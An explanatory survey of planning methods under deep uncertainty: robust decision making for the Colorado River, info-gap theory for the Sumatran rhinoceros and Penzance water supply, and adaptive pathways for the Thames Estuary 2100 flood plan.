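Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for planners who cannot decide which forecasts to believe. Analysts run each strategy through many simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. One of its most extensive applications is a 2012 US government study of the Colorado River.

RDM grew out of an argument about war simulations at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. In 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the fighting would go. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics wondered what that insight was worth. In 1993, the RAND researcher Steven Bankes argued that a model that cannot predict reliably can still show what follows from many different assumptions.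 RDM combines this idea with a planning technique developed for the US Army, in which planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and ask which could fail. Robert Lempert, one of RDM's developers, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) that RDM aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

### The river and its forecasts

The Colorado supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. A 1922 compact grants 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) a year to the Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). A 1944 treaty grants Mexico another 1.5 maf a year. An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and is about 1.2 million litres.

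These claims add up to 16.5 maf. Since 1906, the river's natural flow (what it would carry without dams and diversions) has averaged only 14.6 maf at Lees Ferry, near the boundary between the two basins. Two reservoirs, Lake Powell just upstream of Lees Ferry and Lake Mead downstream, store water from wet years for use in dry ones.

In January 2010, the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the large dams, began to study how to keep the water supply reliable for the next 50 years, including which new supplies and savings to invest in and when. Water agencies traditionally estimate future supply from the statistics of past flows, but for the Colorado the estimate depends on which years they use. The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) gives an average annual flow of 14.6 million acre-feet (maf) for 1906–2024, 13.0 maf for 1988–2024 and 12.4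 maf for 2000–2024. Reconstructions of earlier flows also show a severe drought from 1576 to 1600.

Scientists expect the river to become drier, but climate models do not settle how fast or by how much. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) states that scientists have no agreed way of assigning probabilities to future flows. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods that includes RDM.) A planner can still calculate a risk from one set of flows, such as the percentage of simulations in which a reservoir falls too low. But if the set is too wet, the calculation will understate the risk, and if it is too dry, the plan will be needlessly expensive.

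### What went into the simulations

The study team brought in RAND in January 2012, and RAND's *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves et al., 2013) describes the work. In a robust decision making (RDM) study, the people involved first agree on four lists.

| List | Entries for the Colorado |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | River flows, drawn from measurements, reconstructions of earlier centuries and climate models; six scenarios of demand; two of reservoir operation |
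| Policy levers | Urban and farm conservation, wastewater reuse, desalination and other ways to save or add water |
| Relationships | The bureau's computer model of the river and 12 reservoirs, which runs month by month from 2012 to 2060 |
| Measures of success | Lake Mead stays above 1,000 feet; flow from the Upper to the Lower Basin averages at least 7.5 maf a year over ten years |

The study also tracked hydropower, recreation and the health of ecosystems, but the main analysis used the two measures in the table. Combining the uncertainties produced 23,508 futures, which implies 1,959 different flow sequences (23,508 ÷ 12). The analysts first tested the river's existing management in every future, and it missed both goals in many of them.

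### Finding the conditions for failure

To make thousands of failed simulations useful to a water manager, RDM analysts look for what the failures have in common. In this step, called "scenario discovery", they usually use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). PRIM searches for a "box", a set of limits on a few variables, that contains mostly failures. Analysts judge a box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of the futures inside it that are failures.

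Suppose a strategy fails in 400 of 1,000 futures. The counts in this table are invented to show how raising one of the two numbers tends to lower the other.

| Limits of the box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 400 | 100% | 40% |
| Average flow below 15 maf | 600 | 380 | 95% | 63% |
| The same, with an eight-year drought below 13 maf | 400 | 340 | 85% | 85% |
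| Average flow below 14 maf, with the same drought | 200 | 192 | 48% | 96% |

PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries trimming a thin slice from either end of each variable's range, keeps the cut that raises density most, and repeats. This produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the analysts choose one. Here they would probably choose the third, since the fourth misses more than half the failures. They may also drop a variable that adds little accuracy, because a box with two limits is easier to understand than one with six.

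In the actual study, Lake Mead and the Lower Basin were at risk if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 maf and it also went through an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 maf. The climate projections that led to such flows were all at least 2°F warmer than the past, with precipitation below 105% of its historical average. Even a slightly wetter climate could therefore leave the Lower Basin short of water, because warmth reduces the share of rain and snow that reaches the river.

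The study team called this scenario Low Historical Supply because such flows had already occurred. People who distrusted climate models could therefore take it seriously. The Upper Basin's failures came from a different scenario, Declining Supply, which appeared only in projections.

### Revising the strategy

The participants next assembled four portfolios of measures. One prioritized reliable supply and another the environment. A third contained every measure from those two, and a fourth contained only the measures common to both. Within each portfolio, the analysts ranked the measures by how much water they would yield per dollar.

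The simulation implemented a portfolio in stages. Each year, a simulated manager checked three signposts: the level of Lake Mead, the level of Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set triggers, the manager started the next measure on the list. The same strategy therefore led to little investment in a wet future and a great deal in a dry one.

No portfolio was best on every measure. In the Declining Supply futures, the all-inclusive portfolio and the one that favoured reliability left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years and cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. The environmental portfolio cost $4.75–5.25 billion a year but protected the lake less well. The portfolio of common measures had the widest support and limited costs, but less potential to prevent shortages. In RDM, the people affected by such a choice are the ones who make it.

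In 2015, Evan Bloom extended the analysis by varying the triggers. Triggers that started investment earlier prevented more failures but widened the range of possible costs. Bloom also tested two fixed strategies. Keeping current management had high regret in dry futures, and carrying out every measure had high regret in wet ones. The adaptive strategies were more balanced, though some still led to building too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because a few years of observations are a poor predictor of the next few decades.

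Bloom then reintroduced probabilities. In one example, a planner in 2012 assigns a 50% chance to declining supply, 25% to severe decline and 25% to anything milder. Flows stay near average until 2020 and then fall, bringing the long-term average to about 12 maf. By 2040 the planner has ruled out the milder futures but still cannot tell whether the decline is severe. Investments that take years to build have to start before the planner knows.

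Bloom therefore drew up a schedule with a decision point. If the river stayed below its historical flow and suffered a severe drought, managers would need 2.1 maf a year of extra supply or savings by 2030. If the evidence by then pointed to severe decline, they would need more than 3.6 maf during the following decade. Once the probability of severe decline reached about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the basin would need bigger changes such as water markets or new technologies. People who disagree about the probability can use this threshold, like the cut-offs in Jones's model, to see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

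### What happened after 2012

The basin's managers later developed some of the measures with the least regret. The analysis's effect on larger decisions is harder to trace. The states and the federal government agreed on further drought measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024, but the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) acknowledges that the reservoirs kept falling. In August 2026, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

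The conditions that the study identified as dangerous soon occurred. During the worst ten-year drought on record, from 2012 to 2021, the river's natural flow averaged 11.8 maf a year, well below the 13 maf in the Low Historical Supply scenario. One dry decade cannot show that the study's futures were well chosen, but it suggests that a lack of warning was not the basin's main problem.

### The rules after 2026

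The 2007 rules for operating the two reservoirs expired at the end of September 2026. To compare possible replacements, the bureau simulated each one in 1,200 futures, combining 400 flow sequences with three sets of starting reservoir levels. It scored each replacement by the share of futures in which it met a goal, a form of robust satisficing. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060. Below 3,490 feet, water cannot reach the turbines and can leave only through lower outlets. The bureau is unsure how reliably these outlets could carry the river's flow for long periods.

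The bureau again used PRIM to find the conditions for failure, but with only one flow statistic at a time to keep the results simple. Under the Supply Driven alternative, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the flow averages less than 11.9 maf a year over ten years. The average for 2012–2021 was 11.8 maf, so the alternative would probably fail if those flows recurred, and people can use that finding without agreeing on how likely a recurrence is.

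People outside the bureau could also design and test their own strategies on a public website. By November 2025, its 791 registered users had created 356 strategies, and the bureau says the site played a major role in shaping the Maximum Operational Flexibility alternative. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups praised the analysis for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover.

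The final comparison covered six alternatives and appears in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). The cuts in the table include assumed reductions for Mexico.

| Alternative | Yearly release from Lake Powell | Largest yearly cut in deliveries from Lake Mead |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | 8.23 maf | 0.6 maf |
| Basic Coordination | 7.0–9.5 maf | 1.48 maf |
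| Supply Driven | 65% of average natural flow over three years | 2.1 maf |
| Enhanced Coordination | 4.7–10.8 maf | 3.0 maf |
| Preferred Alternative, as modelled | 5.0–12.0 maf | 3.6 maf |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 5.0–11.0 maf | 4.0 maf |

The bureau found several ways to balance storage against deliveries if the river recovers. In critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

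The seven states did not agree on a plan, although the Secretary of the Interior brought their governors together several times. In August 2026, the Interior Department adopted the Preferred Alternative, a ten-year framework under which it expects to write new operating rules every two years. Cuts to the three Lower Basin states can reach 3.0 million acre-feet a year. The department chose this framework mainly because of the drought, the record-low reservoirs and the lack of agreement. The framework is adaptive, as robust decision making recommends, but the department chose it at least partly to leave room for a later deal.

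The first rules cut deliveries by 1.25 million acre-feet (maf) a year in 2027 and 2028, according to KSL's *The first lawsuit has been filed over feds' new plan*. That is a sixth of the Lower Basin's normal 7.5 maf. Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). The department used proposals from the Lower Basin states to model how to share the cut.

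Two lawsuits now challenge the framework. Newsday's *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules* (2026) reports that Nevada and two of its water agencies sued in August because the Upper Basin faces no mandatory cuts. In December, the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued over two threatened fish in the Grand Canyon. Low water in Lake Powell lets invasive bass pass through the dam and eat the young of native fish. The bureau stopped the bass from spawning in 2024 and 2025 by releasing cooler water, but not in 2026. According to the complaint, the wildlife agency's opinion on the new rules requires the bureau only to monitor the fish and report how many are harmed. If so, the rules include a signpost for the fish but no trigger that would require the bureau to act.

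### What the model leaves out

Running a model thousands of times cannot reveal a danger that the model omits or that nobody thought to measure. The main analysis in 2012 measured success by the level of Lake Mead and the flow between the basins, but since 2021 the department has repeatedly taken emergency action to protect the dam at Lake Powell.

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert recommends "model pluralism", or not relying on any one model, and expects experts and decision-makers to be surprised whatever they do. The Bureau of Reclamation followed this advice in part, using separate models for electricity, water temperature, invasive fish and dust. The contents page of its final study also lists separate tests of its assumptions about Upper Basin demand and deliveries to Mexico. But the models of other resources rely on projections from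 the hydrologic modelling, so an error in those projections could affect all of them.

The list of options can also be too short. The Center for Biological Diversity complains that the bureau never considered decommissioning, modifying or bypassing the dam at Lake Powell. If that is true, simulating more futures could not have shown whether one of those options was better. RDM does encourage people to add options after each round, and Bloom's 30% threshold shows that an analysis can expose the limits of its own list. But someone with the authority must still agree to study the missing options.

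### Counting futures

A more technical objection is that counting futures implicitly assigns them probabilities. Suppose one strategy succeeds in 90% of wet futures and 20% of dry ones, while another succeeds in 60% of both. If half the futures are wet, the first strategy scores 55% and the second 60%. If 70% are wet, the first scores 69% and the second still scores 60%. The ranking therefore depends on what share of wet futures the analyst chose to include.

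Before choosing sequences from one collection of 5,600, the bureau removed 996 that were very wet, to stop "dubious high flows" from making the whole set wetter. It then picked sequences that differed as much as possible from those it already had. This is a good way to cover a wide range of conditions, but it makes the number of sequences of each type a poor guide to how likely that type is. About half the sequences in the final set were drier than the 1988–2024 average, and another analyst could reasonably have chosen a different mix.

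The bureau replies that its scores are only for ranking the alternatives and do not measure the likelihood of success. This does not answer the objection, because a different mix can change the ranking.

The conditions for failure are a better defence because a limit such as 11.9 maf depends less on the mix of futures. But the bureau sets each limit so that about 90% of the futures that PRIM classes as safe really are safe, and that percentage still depends on the mix. If the bureau added many very wet futures in which the strategy succeeds, the percentage would rise. The bureau could then set a lower limit, and the strategy would look safer.

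Analysts can address the problem more directly by repeating the ranking with several sets of weights, which lets people see the weights and object to them. RDM studies sometimes do this, and Bloom showed which strategy was best for each combination of probabilities. Apart from the question of how to count futures, philosophers also dispute whether robust satisficing is a sound rule.

### Cost and evidence

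*Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) recommends RDM for climate policy. It accepts that RDM may take more resources than conventional modelling but argues that the stakes justify this. For the Colorado process, the bureau gave six training webinars, built the website and held three to six meetings on each of 17 resources, such as water quality and recreation, to agree on what counted as success. This led to more than 100 separate analyses. Federal law would have required an environmental review anyway, so not all of this work is due to the method. Many smaller RDM studies run on a laptop.

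There is little good evidence that RDM improves outcomes, and its own developers say its effectiveness needs more evaluation. Lempert argues that methods of this kind can "repair the fractured conversations" between experts, decision-makers and the public. The Colorado is a discouraging example, because years of shared modelling ended with two lawsuits and no agreement. It would be unfair to blame all of this on the method, because the states disagree about who should give up water, and simulations cannot settle that. The talks might have gone worse without a shared set of facts. The bureau believes the work strengthened relationships across the basin, but it admits this is hard to quantify, and it is judging its own project.

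A fair test of RDM would compare similar water agencies that did and did not use it, and follow them for long enough to include a serious drought. An alliance of ten large US water utilities recommends DMDU methods as best practice. This is evidence that planners find the methods useful, but it does not show that utilities using them have fewer shortages or waste less money.

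## The Sumatran rhinoceros: info-gap decision theory

Info-gap decision theory ranks options by how wrong a best estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable. An analyst starts from one estimate and considers larger and larger errors in it, so the ranking does not depend on how many futures of each kind the analyst simulates, as it can in robust decision making. Yakov Ben-Haim published the method in 2001 for problems in which people have an estimate but cannot say how large its error might be. *Robust decision-making under severe uncertainty for conservation management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) used it to compare ways of saving the Sumatran rhinoceros.

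### The options and the estimates

By the mid-1980s, only a few small populations of Sumatran rhinoceros survived in South-East Asia, and logging and dam building threatened their unprotected habitat. In *Managing Critically Endangered Species* (1987), Maguire, Seal and Brussard used a decision tree to compare the options and found that captive breeding had the highest expected utility. Conservationists then tried it, but numbers did not increase, and capturing wild animals seriously harmed at least some of the remaining populations.

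Regan and colleagues reworked a simplified version of the problem with three options: moving animals to other sites (translocation), creating a new reserve, and breeding rhinos in captivity. The utility of each option is the chance that the population survives for 30 years, which depends on the unknown main cause of the decline. One possible cause is "demographic accidents", chance events that can wipe out a small population, such as a run of male births.

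| Main cause of decline | Probability | Survival with translocation | With a new reserve | With captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poaching | 10% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Loss of habitat | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Demographic accidents | 50% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Disease | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| **Expected chance of survival** | | **9.5%** | **14%** | **19.5%** |

Captive breeding again has the highest expected utility, at 19.5%. Almost half of that comes from a single estimate, the 90% chance of survival if poaching is the main threat.

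The estimates are weak. The researchers based the probabilities on their own reading of the literature, which they say is close to normal practice in conservation, and they chose the survival chances only for illustration. They also assumed that the rhinos face one threat at a time, although they probably face all four at once.

### Measuring robustness

An info-gap analysis has three parts. The first is a best estimate, here all the probabilities and survival chances in the table. The second is a set of possibilities around that estimate, which widens as a number α, the "horizon of uncertainty", increases. At α = 0.2, each number can be up to a fifth above or below its estimate, so the 20% chance of survival in a new reserve if habitat loss is the main threat could be from 16% to 24%. The four probabilities must still add up to 100%. Nobody knows how large α is, and the method sets no upper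 limit on it.

The third part is a required result, r_c, which here is the lowest expected chance of survival that the manager will accept. If R(q, u) is the result of option q when the true values are u, and U(α) is the set of possible values at horizon α, the robustness of the option is

α̂(q, r_c) = the largest α at which the lowest R(q, u) for any u in U(α) is still at least r_c.

For captive breeding at α = 0.2, the worst case lowers every survival chance by a fifth. It also raises the probability of demographic accidents, against which captive breeding is nearly useless, from 50% to 60%, and lowers the other three probabilities by a fifth. The expected chance of survival is then

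0.08 × 72% + 0.24 × 16% + 0.6 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 32% = 12.6%.

If the manager requires 12.6%, the robustness of captive breeding is therefore 0.2. Repeating the calculation for the other options and horizons gives these worst cases:

| Horizon α | Translocation | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
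| 0.6 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each wider set contains the narrower ones, so the worst case can only get worse as α grows. Robustness therefore falls as the requirement rises. Captive breeding has a robustness of 0.51 if the manager requires a 5% chance of survival, 0.22 for 12%, and zero for the full 19.5%. Every option has zero robustness if the manager requires exactly what its estimate predicts, and Ben-Haim uses this to argue against choosing an option only because its predicted result is best.

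### Why the ranking changes

At α = 0, captive breeding gives the rhino a higher expected chance of survival than the reserve, but it loses this lead as α grows. The chance of survival under captive breeding ranges from 1% to 90% depending on the cause of the decline, so the expected chance falls sharply if poaching is less likely and demographic accidents are more likely than expected. The range for the reserve is only 9% to 25%, so a mistake about the cause matters less. The worst case is (1 − α) × (19.5 − 18.5α)% for captive breeding and (1 − α) × (14 − 5α)% for the reserve. The two are equal when 5.5 = 13.5α, which gives an α of 0.41 and an expected chance of survival of 7.1%.

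A manager who requires a chance between 7.1% and 19.5% should therefore choose captive breeding, and one who would accept less than 7.1% should choose the reserve. No option meets a requirement above 19.5%, even if the estimates are exactly right, so a manager who requires that much must accept a lower chance or look for other options.

Regan and colleagues describe the reserve's advantage as larger than this. They say the reserve overtakes captive breeding at an α of about 0.15, but their table and formulas give 0.41. They recommend captive breeding for a requirement of 12% and the reserve for 7%. But at 7%, the formulas give the two options almost the same robustness, 0.413 for the reserve and 0.411 for captive breeding. The example still shows how a ranking can reverse, but it is a weak argument for the reserve.

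The failure of the real breeding programme does not show that info-gap would have given better advice, either. Regan and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure. The original analysis may have left out important causes of decline, treated overlapping causes as separate, or ignored changes over time. Its numbers may also have been wrong, or they may have been right and the outcome unlucky. Info-gap, as they applied it, deals only with wrong numbers. Even then, if a programme expected to work well hardly works at all, the estimate is wrong by nearly 100%, and when info-gap allows for errors that large, the worst case for every option is close to zero.

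### Windfalls

Errors can also be favourable. Ben-Haim's opportuneness function measures how wrong the estimates must be before a much better result, r_w, becomes possible:

β̂(q, r_w) = the smallest α at which the highest R(q, u) for any u in U(α) is at least r_w.

A low value is good here, because a small error could then be enough for a windfall. Regan and colleagues did not calculate opportuneness, but their table contains the necessary numbers. If a windfall means an expected chance of survival of at least 25%, β̂ is 0.14 for captive breeding, 0.51 for the reserve and 0.87 for translocation. Captive breeding has the lowest value because its survival chances are uneven, which also makes it fragile.

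In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) uses the term "innovation dilemma" for a choice between a promising but uncertain option and a better-known, more modest one. He suggests using opportuneness to break ties between options of similar robustness. At the 7% requirement, this would favour captive breeding, the opposite of what Regan and colleagues recommended. In *Integrating info-gap decision theory with robust population management*, van der Burg and Tyre (2011) used both measures to study the mountain plover, a North American bird.

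### Water for Penzance

Researchers have also used info-gap to compare plans for water supply. In *Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty*, Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan (2012) studied the Drift reservoir in Cornwall, which meets about 89% of demand around Penzance. They compared 81 options, including enlarging the reservoir, using water more efficiently, collecting rainwater at home and reusing "greywater" from baths and sinks.

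The standard planning method in England and Wales adds a safety margin, based on a limited range of errors, to forecast demand. Korteling and colleagues started from the central forecasts and worsened supply and demand together in steps, simulating 25 years of operation at each one. The tenth step reached the edge of the range that planners normally consider. They then kept worsening four of the quantities, such as the effect of climate change on river flows, until the reservoir ran dry.

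Most options did reasonably well over the part of the range that planners use to set the safety margin, but only five lasted past the tenth step. Collecting rainwater and reusing greywater in 75% of homes was at first more robust than enlarging the reservoir by 200 million litres, a sixth of its capacity. The larger reservoir briefly became the better option just before the tenth step, but it failed before the household measures did. A planner who stopped at the usual safety margin would have missed these differences.

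This approach needs few simulations because it follows only two paths, one on which everything gets worse and one on which everything gets better. When Korteling and colleagues tried random combinations of errors for one option, all the results fell between those two paths. But they warn that the ranking of options could differ if supply and demand changed in different patterns. The plan that works best when rainfall is low and demand is high may not be the best one for a severe drought with ordinary demand.

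### A search around a poor estimate

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has criticised info-gap since 2006. His main objection, set out in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007), is that info-gap examines only the area around an estimate that its users admit is poor. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), he notes that Ben-Haim himself assumes the estimate may be little more than a guess and is likely to be substantially wrong. If so, the true value may lie far outside that area.

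An option's robustness score depends only on the smallest error that makes it fail, not on how it performs under larger errors. Suppose option A fails only if the true value is 10–12% above the estimate, while option B fails whenever the error exceeds 15% in either direction. Info-gap ranks B above A, although A succeeds for nearly every possible error. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives a similar example, in which the method ranks an option that fails almost everywhere above one that succeeds almost everywhere.

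The estimate also determines which option looks best. Sniedovich shows this with an investor who splits money between two securities and requires a value of at least 10 for each unit invested. If the best estimates of the securities' future values are 16 and 14, the info-gap choice is to put 60% into the first, which tolerates a combined error of 7.2. If both estimates are 20, the choice is an equal split, which tolerates an error of 14.1. As the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the recommended share in the first security rises from 0% to 100%. Sniedovich asks why an investor who distrusts all of these estimates should follow the advice based on any one of them.

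He concludes that when uncertainty is severe, there is no reason to concentrate on values near the estimate, as the method does, because if the estimate were good enough for those values to matter most, the uncertainty would not be severe. In *Fooled by local robustness* (2012), he warned applied ecologists that a decision can be robust near an estimate without being robust over the whole range of possibilities.

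Ben-Haim replies that every analysis has to start from the models people have, and that refusing to act on imperfect knowledge would lead to paralysis. He argues that starting from a model does not make the method local, because how far from the estimate one can trust an option depends on how large an error the option tolerates. He adds that the analyst must judge whether a given robustness is large.

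Ben-Haim's reply is fair for options that tolerate enormous errors, but few do, and the analyst needs some idea of the likely error to judge the others. A robustness of 0.41 would be reassuring if past estimates of species' survival had usually been within 20% of the truth, but not if they had often been wrong by 80%. So the reply relies on information that people are supposed to lack in the situations he designed the method for.

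He also argues that the more robust option is often the one more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. In his simplest case, one option has a certain result. If that result meets the requirement, the option is sure to succeed, and if not, the alternative cannot do worse. Either way, the more robust option is at least as likely to succeed. He says the same holds in many less certain cases, "though not invariably", and cites evidence that foraging animals and financial markets favour robust strategies. Options A and B above are an exception, because A, though less robust, would be more likely to succeed unless the true error fell mostly within the narrow range where A fails.

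In 2008 Mark Burgman, who worked on the rhinoceros study, defended a more modest use of info-gap. He argued that people eventually have to buy the land or build the fence, and then want to know how wrong their estimates can be before the plan fails. Sniedovich answered that ecologists were using info-gap to choose between plans under severe uncertainty, rather than to check a plan they had already chosen. That is true of the rhinoceros study, which used info-gap to rank the three options. Burgman's version is easier to defend, because knowing how much error a plan tolerates is useful even if a planner does not choose the plan on that basis alone.

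### Is info-gap a form of maximin?

Ben-Haim presented info-gap as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich proved that it is a special case of maximin.

The proof works like a game. A manager names an option and a horizon α, and an opponent then chooses the most damaging values within that horizon. The manager scores α if the result still meets the requirement and zero if it does not. With a requirement of 7%, naming the reserve and 0.4 scores 0.4, because no error of up to 40% makes the reserve fail. Naming the reserve and 0.5 scores zero. A manager who follows maximin names the option and horizon with the highest guaranteed score, which means choosing the most robust option. In symbols, the manager solves

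maximise over q and α: the minimum over u in U(α) of α × [r_c ≤ R(q, u)],

where the bracket equals 1 if the requirement is met and 0 if it is not. In *Response to Burgman and Regan* (Sniedovich, 2014), he adds that the same measure had existed since about 1960 under the name "radius of stability".

Ben-Haim answers that the two methods address different questions. With maximin, people work out how bad the worst case is, so they must be able to say what it is. Info-gap is used to find how wrong the models can be before the result becomes unacceptable, which people can do without knowing the largest possible error. He says the two methods sometimes lead to different policies.

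Both men are right, because they apply maximin to different things. In Sniedovich's game, the score is the size of the error that the manager can tolerate, whereas Ben-Haim means maximin applied directly to the outcome, such as the rhinos' survival. If the error has no limit, the worst case for all three options is a zero chance of survival, so maximin applied to survival cannot choose between them, but info-gap can. Some users of info-gap accept the connection. Wintle and colleagues wrote in 2011 that info-gap "generalizes the maximin strategy", according to an extract in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011).

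The proof undermines the claim that info-gap is new, but it does not show that the method gives bad advice. Sniedovich says the flaw is that info-gap searches around a single estimate, not that it uses maximin, which engineers and economists apply successfully over whole ranges of possibilities. His objection about poor estimates does not depend on the proof.

### The size and shape of the errors

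*Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviews the use of info-gap in ecology. The review, whose main conclusions Sniedovich reproduces, advises ecologists not to use info-gap as the default method for severe uncertainty. It identifies four problems: the method is sensitive to the initial estimates, it searches only around them, the way it describes errors is arbitrary, and its users introduce ideas of plausibility without justifying them.

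In the rhinoceros study, a single invented estimate has a large effect on the info-gap recommendation, just as it does on expected utility. If captive breeding gave the population a 40% chance of surviving poaching, instead of 90%, it would still have the highest expected utility, at 14.5% against 14% for the reserve. But the reserve would overtake it at an α of 0.06, instead of 0.41, and would be more robust for any requirement below about 13%.

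How errors are described matters as much. Regan and colleagues let every number vary by the same proportion. At α = 0.5, the estimated 1% chance of surviving demographic accidents with captive breeding can therefore vary only between 0.5% and 1.5%, as if it were known very precisely. If every number could instead vary by the same number of percentage points, captive breeding would stay ahead of the reserve until both worst cases reached zero, at 20 points, so the ranking would never reverse. The evidence about rhinos doesn't show which description is better.

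The problem with plausibility arises when a user sees a robustness of, say, 0.4 and decides that errors that large are unlikely. According to Hayes and colleagues, this contradicts the method's premise that nobody knows how large the errors may be. The contradiction disappears if the user has evidence about the size of the errors, such as a record of past forecasts. But a user with a good enough record could also estimate probabilities from it, and would then have less need for info-gap, which doesn't use probabilities.

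Hayes and colleagues do not reject info-gap altogether, but they ask its users to explain why it should give useful answers in their particular case, instead of just claiming that it handles severe uncertainty. Korteling and colleagues come closer to doing this than the rhinoceros study does. Their central forecasts and ranges of error came from the water company's own planning, and they could see which options failed just outside those ranges.

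Ben-Haim developed the method further in *Managing Uncertainty in Decision Making for Conservation Biology* (2023). He observes that many conservation studies have allowed for errors in individual numbers but not in the relationships between them. For example, biologists may be unsure of the shape of the curve that links a plant's growing conditions to its reproduction, as well as the numbers along it. He applies info-gap to this kind of error in a study of an endangered plant, and uses robustness to judge the value of collecting new information. Allowing for errors in the curve's shape covers mistakes that the rhinoceros study could not, but the analyst still has to start from a best estimate of the curve. Sniedovich (2022) has continued to press the objections he first raised in 2006.

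## The Thames estuary: adaptive pathways

An adaptive pathway is a plan made of a sequence of actions, with switches between them set in advance and tied to observed conditions. Regan and colleagues used info-gap to choose one of three options for the rhinoceros on the basis of a poor estimate. Planners who use adaptive pathways divide the decision up instead. They commit only to the steps that cannot wait, and agree in advance what evidence would start the later ones. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan to protect London from the sea. Work on it began in 2002, and the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) was the first version. (The Environment Agency manages flood risk in England.)

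### A barrier and 330 kilometres of walls

London is most at risk when a storm in the North Sea coincides with a high tide and drives an unusually high "storm tide" up the Thames. A catastrophic flood in 1953 led the government to build the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London. The rest of the system includes 330 km of walls and embankments, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Upstream of the barrier, the walls only have to hold back ordinary high tides, because the agency closes the gates when it expects a storm tide. The walls downstream are higher because the barrier doesn't protect that part of the river.

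About 1.42 million people live behind these defences, in homes worth £321 billion, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) ten-year monitoring review. The barrier is high enough to protect central London from a storm tide with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

Sea level rise weakens the system in two ways. Storm tides get higher and will eventually be too high for the barrier. Ordinary high tides get higher too, so the agency has to close the gates more often to protect the low walls upstream. More closures leave less time for maintenance, so to keep the gates reliable, the agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average.

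### How far the sea may rise

The Environment Agency based its original plan on a sea level rise of 90 cm by 2100 but made it adaptable to 2.7 metres, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's summary of the plan's first review. Notes for an Environment Agency (2021) presentation give the upper figure as more than 4 metres. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) notes that official projections from 2018 give a rise of up to 1.15 metres by 2100 in their higher scenario.

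Newer research gives lower central figures and a much more extreme worst case. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study that projected a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. The study also found that the sea could rise by more than 15 metres by 2300 if the ice sheets became unstable.

The agency doesn't have to decide which projection within the plan's range to believe. If the sea rises faster, each defence stops being enough sooner, but the defences still have to reach the same heights. If projections became much higher, the agency could switch to a different set of actions.

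### The thresholds and the options

The table shows when the agency expects each part of the system to stop being enough, and what it plans to do by then.

| Threshold | Response | Date in 2012 plan | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream walls too low for storm tides | Raise them by 30–60 cm | 2040 | 2040 |
| Upstream walls so low that the barrier closes too often | Raise some of them by about 50 cm | 2065 | 2050 |
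| Barrier no longer gives enough protection against storm tides | Upgrade or replace it | 2070 | 2070 |
| Downstream walls too low again | Raise them by a further 100–150 cm | 2070 | 2070 |
| Upstream walls too low again | Raise some of them by a further 50 cm | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency is considering seven options for the barrier itself. It could upgrade the present barrier, or first create flood storage on four areas of marsh, which would lower storm tides and postpone the upgrade. It could build a new barrier further downstream, at either Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. The other three options are more expensive designs, one for each of the three barrier sites, with locks for ships and a second set of gates so that one set can work while engineers maintain the other.

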